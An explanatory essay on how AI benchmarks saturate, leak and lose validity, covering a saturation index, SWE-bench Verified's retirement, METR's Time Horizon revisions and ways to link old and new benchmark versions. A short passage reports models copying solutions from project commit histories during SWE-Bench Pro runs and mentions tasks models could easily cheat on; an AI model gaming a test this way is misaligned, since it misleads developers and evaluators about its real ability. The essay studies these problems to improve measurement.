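Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when its top models' scores are near the ceiling and too close together to tell the models apart. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, such as five models all at 10%, the benchmark has only *stagnated*. That is no reason to retire it, because the scores of better models may spread out again.

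To measure the bunching, they divide the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*).

The saturation index is e^(−*R*²), which is 1 when the scores are identical. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 42.9% of those less than two years old.

These figures depend heavily on *m*. Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of tasks so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and the two scores are 80% and 75%. With *m* = √500 the index is 0.85, which counts as high saturation, but with *m* = 500 it is 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of tasks instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index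 is therefore more useful for finding which benchmark needs attention first than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. To find the real ceiling, builders have to look for tasks that no one could pass.

### How the gap widens without cheating

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. This happens to a benchmark of professional work because its builders included only part of that work. A developer keeps whichever version of a model scores higher and trains it on more tasks like those it failed. The model then improves at the tested work, and at the rest only where the same skills help.

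By the earlier formula for omitted work, the score exceeds the success rate over the whole job by (1 − *c*)(*p* − *q*), where *c* is the coverage and *p* and *q* are the success rates on the covered work and the rest. Suppose *c* is 0.45, and in a year *p* rises from 60% to 90% while *q* rises from 50% to 55% (invented figures). The score rises by 30 points, but success over the whole job rises by only 16, from about 55% to 71%. The gap grows from 5.5 points to about 19 without any cheating, and the 90% is accurate for the covered work.

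The same thing can happen within a single task. Training a model on software tests will probably produce patches that work more often but are not much easier to maintain. That would fit METR's finding that GPT-5 did much better on the tests than when maintainers judged its work.

### Leaked answers or training aimed at the test?

Leaked tasks and training aimed at the test both produce scores that overstate how well a model does real work, but they need different repairs. The builder can replace leaked tasks with new ones. More tasks of the same kind won't help when developers have trained a model for the test, so the builder has to restore some of the parts of the real work that the tasks left out.

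Two further measurements can tell the causes apart. The scores here are invented:

| What happened | Published tasks | Fresh tasks of the same kind | Work the benchmark leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Training aimed at this kind of task | 80% | 79% | 50% |
| Improvement across the whole job | 80% | 79% | 75% |

The fresh tasks might be harder by accident. The builder can check this by testing a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. That model can't have seen either set, so it should score about the same on both if they are equally hard.

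Real cases often don't fit neatly into the table. A model may have seen some of the answers and also practiced extensively on similar tasks. Training on reworded copies of the test tasks falls between the two causes, because it helps with close variants but not much else.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both a low ceiling and leaked answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

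In many cases the tasks were at fault. Of the 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit, 49 had tests that enforced details the description didn't require, 26 had tests for features the description didn't mention, and 7 had other faults.

Faulty tasks also helped to reveal the leak, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, based on the Django software, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. Other benchmark builders could use faulty tasks in the same way, because a model that passes many tasks that nobody could solve from the description has probably seen the answers.

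OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, over 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini did this from a task's identification number. These examples show that tasks had leaked, but OpenAI didn't publish a count, so the effect on each model's score is unclear.

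OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of the broken tasks it had found. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. A score of 80.3% is close to the highest possible if the share is 15%, and should be out of reach without lucky guesses or prior knowledge if it is 24%.

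According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes) during the test. Removing the later history from the test environment would fix that kind of leak, but writing new tasks wouldn't.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

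METR kept its task collection and revised it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also altered 53 tasks. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could easily cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

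The revision lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, although none of the models had changed. The highest estimates also became more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

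Readers can easily mistake such a revision for a change in AI itself. METR's old tasks had already given a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold a year, when *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reported that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster" and put the current pace at about the same rate.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers a possible reason why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much. He reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need goes from 2 minutes to 30, then climbs steadily. GPT-4's horizon lies in that flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way. The flat stretch also means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

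METR had changed its testing software as well as its tasks, so it ran some models on every combination. The table gives their time horizons in minutes:

| | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon with either software. The new software lowered the horizon on the old tasks but made almost no difference on the new ones. The margins of error are much wider than most of these differences. Still, without the middle columns, METR would have had little basis for concluding that the software accounted for a small part of the change.

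METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the new task collection "nearly saturated". *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of over eight hours at least some of the time. When models fail so few tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added harder tasks.

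### When the profession changes

A benchmark can go out of date because the work changes, even if its tasks haven't leaked and scores haven't reached a ceiling. If tax preparers hand most of the computing to AI, they will spend more of their hours on review, and a blueprint that gives computing 25% and review 10% will no longer match the job. Tax rules also change, so an answer key may be wrong by the following spring.

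A benchmark's measure can lose its meaning as professionals start using AI. METR reports that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. A comparison between an AI system and a professional also becomes harder to interpret once the professional uses AI.

Builders may want to drop tasks that AI now does well enough, as Epoch AI did with its charts. This keeps the test informative but lowers the scores. If a system passes five of ten tasks and the builder removes three of those five, its score falls from 50% to 29%, even though the system hasn't changed.

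### Four remedies

Keeping tasks private protects against leaked answers and lets the same tasks stay in use for years, so results can be compared over time. It doesn't raise the level of ability the benchmark can measure or stop developers from practising on similar tasks, and it prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults. Privacy also takes some effort, because every test sends the tasks to whoever runs the model. METR uses only providers that agree not to keep the data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only 4 of the 60 they studied were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

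Agents' Last Exam uses rolling replacement, in which builders replace some of the tasks at regular intervals. This limits the damage from leaked tasks, and each version shares enough tasks with the previous one to link their scores. The errors in these links accumulate over many versions. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, a comparison across nine links has an error of 2 × √9 = 6 points.

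A harder version leaves room for scores to improve, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones unless the builder measures how the two versions relate. It may also change what the benchmark measures. MMLU-Pro, the successor to a widely used set of exam questions, MMLU, has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning. If a model scores lower on MMLU-Pro, we can't tell from the score alone which of these changes caused the drop.

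Fresh sampling from current work is the only one of the four that keeps up with changes in the profession. It also makes scores from different years the hardest to compare, because both the AI systems and the work have changed. Suppose last year's model scored 70% on last year's cases and this year's model scores 72% on this year's (invented figures). If last year's model scores only 58% on this year's cases, the 2-point rise understates the progress. The new model is 14 points better at current work, and the cases have become 12 points harder for the old one.

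### Running the old and new versions side by side

That last calculation works because a model can take both tests. School testers use a similar method, but as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, they can rarely have every candidate answer every question. AI models can. The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Before withdrawing the old version, choose models from several developers, including weak ones, so that their scores cover the whole range. Leave out any that may have seen the old answers.
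2. Run all of them on both versions with the same tools, budget and scoring.
3. If the software or the graders have changed too, test that change separately, as METR did.
4. Fit the relation *g*(new) = α + β*g*(old), where *g* puts the scores on a suitable scale, such as a logarithm for time horizons. If β is 1, the new version differs by a constant amount. Otherwise the difference depends on how good the model is.
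5. Publish both sets of scores for the shared models, with the margin of error on the conversion, and don't convert scores far outside the range tested.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, did this for the seven models that METR had measured on both versions. On a logarithmic scale β was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to multiplying by about 2.3 (2^1.206) on the new one. Dividing 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, which agrees fairly well with the shorter doubling time. Costa estimates that METR would have needed about 31 shared models, with the same noise and spread of scores, to detect a 10% departure from a constant shift.

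The choice of scale can change the answer, so a builder should choose it before seeing the results. For six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.976 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but 1.312 with plain percentages.

Builders often leave these runs too late. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. If too few models remain, tasks that appear in both versions can connect them instead. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes how to give more weight to shared questions with many responses and discard those with unstable estimates. For longer periods, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale through the models they have in common, though this scale measures general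 capability rather than performance in any one profession.

Readers can badly misread scores when a publisher changes a benchmark's scale without linking the old scores to the new ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that Artificial Analysis had revised its composite index at least five times without changing its name. The same models typically kept between 56% and 88% of their previous score, so a model with 50 points might have dropped to 28 when the index was revised.

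### When to retire it

Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to set rules for revision and retirement when they design the benchmark, before anyone has a stake in keeping it. The rules should name the use, because a benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still show whether a cheap one meets a minimum standard. A builder should retire a benchmark for a given use if any of these conditions holds and a revision can't fix it:

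- The models that people want to compare differ by less than the margin of error, and they are near the highest score that the sound tasks allow.
- Models do clearly worse on fresh tasks of equal difficulty, and the builder can't replace the leaked ones.
- Broken tasks could account for the differences that people read into the scores.
- Scores keep rising while practitioners accept no more of the work than before.
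- The tasks or their weights no longer match what the profession does.
- Nobody has the time or money to keep checking any of this.
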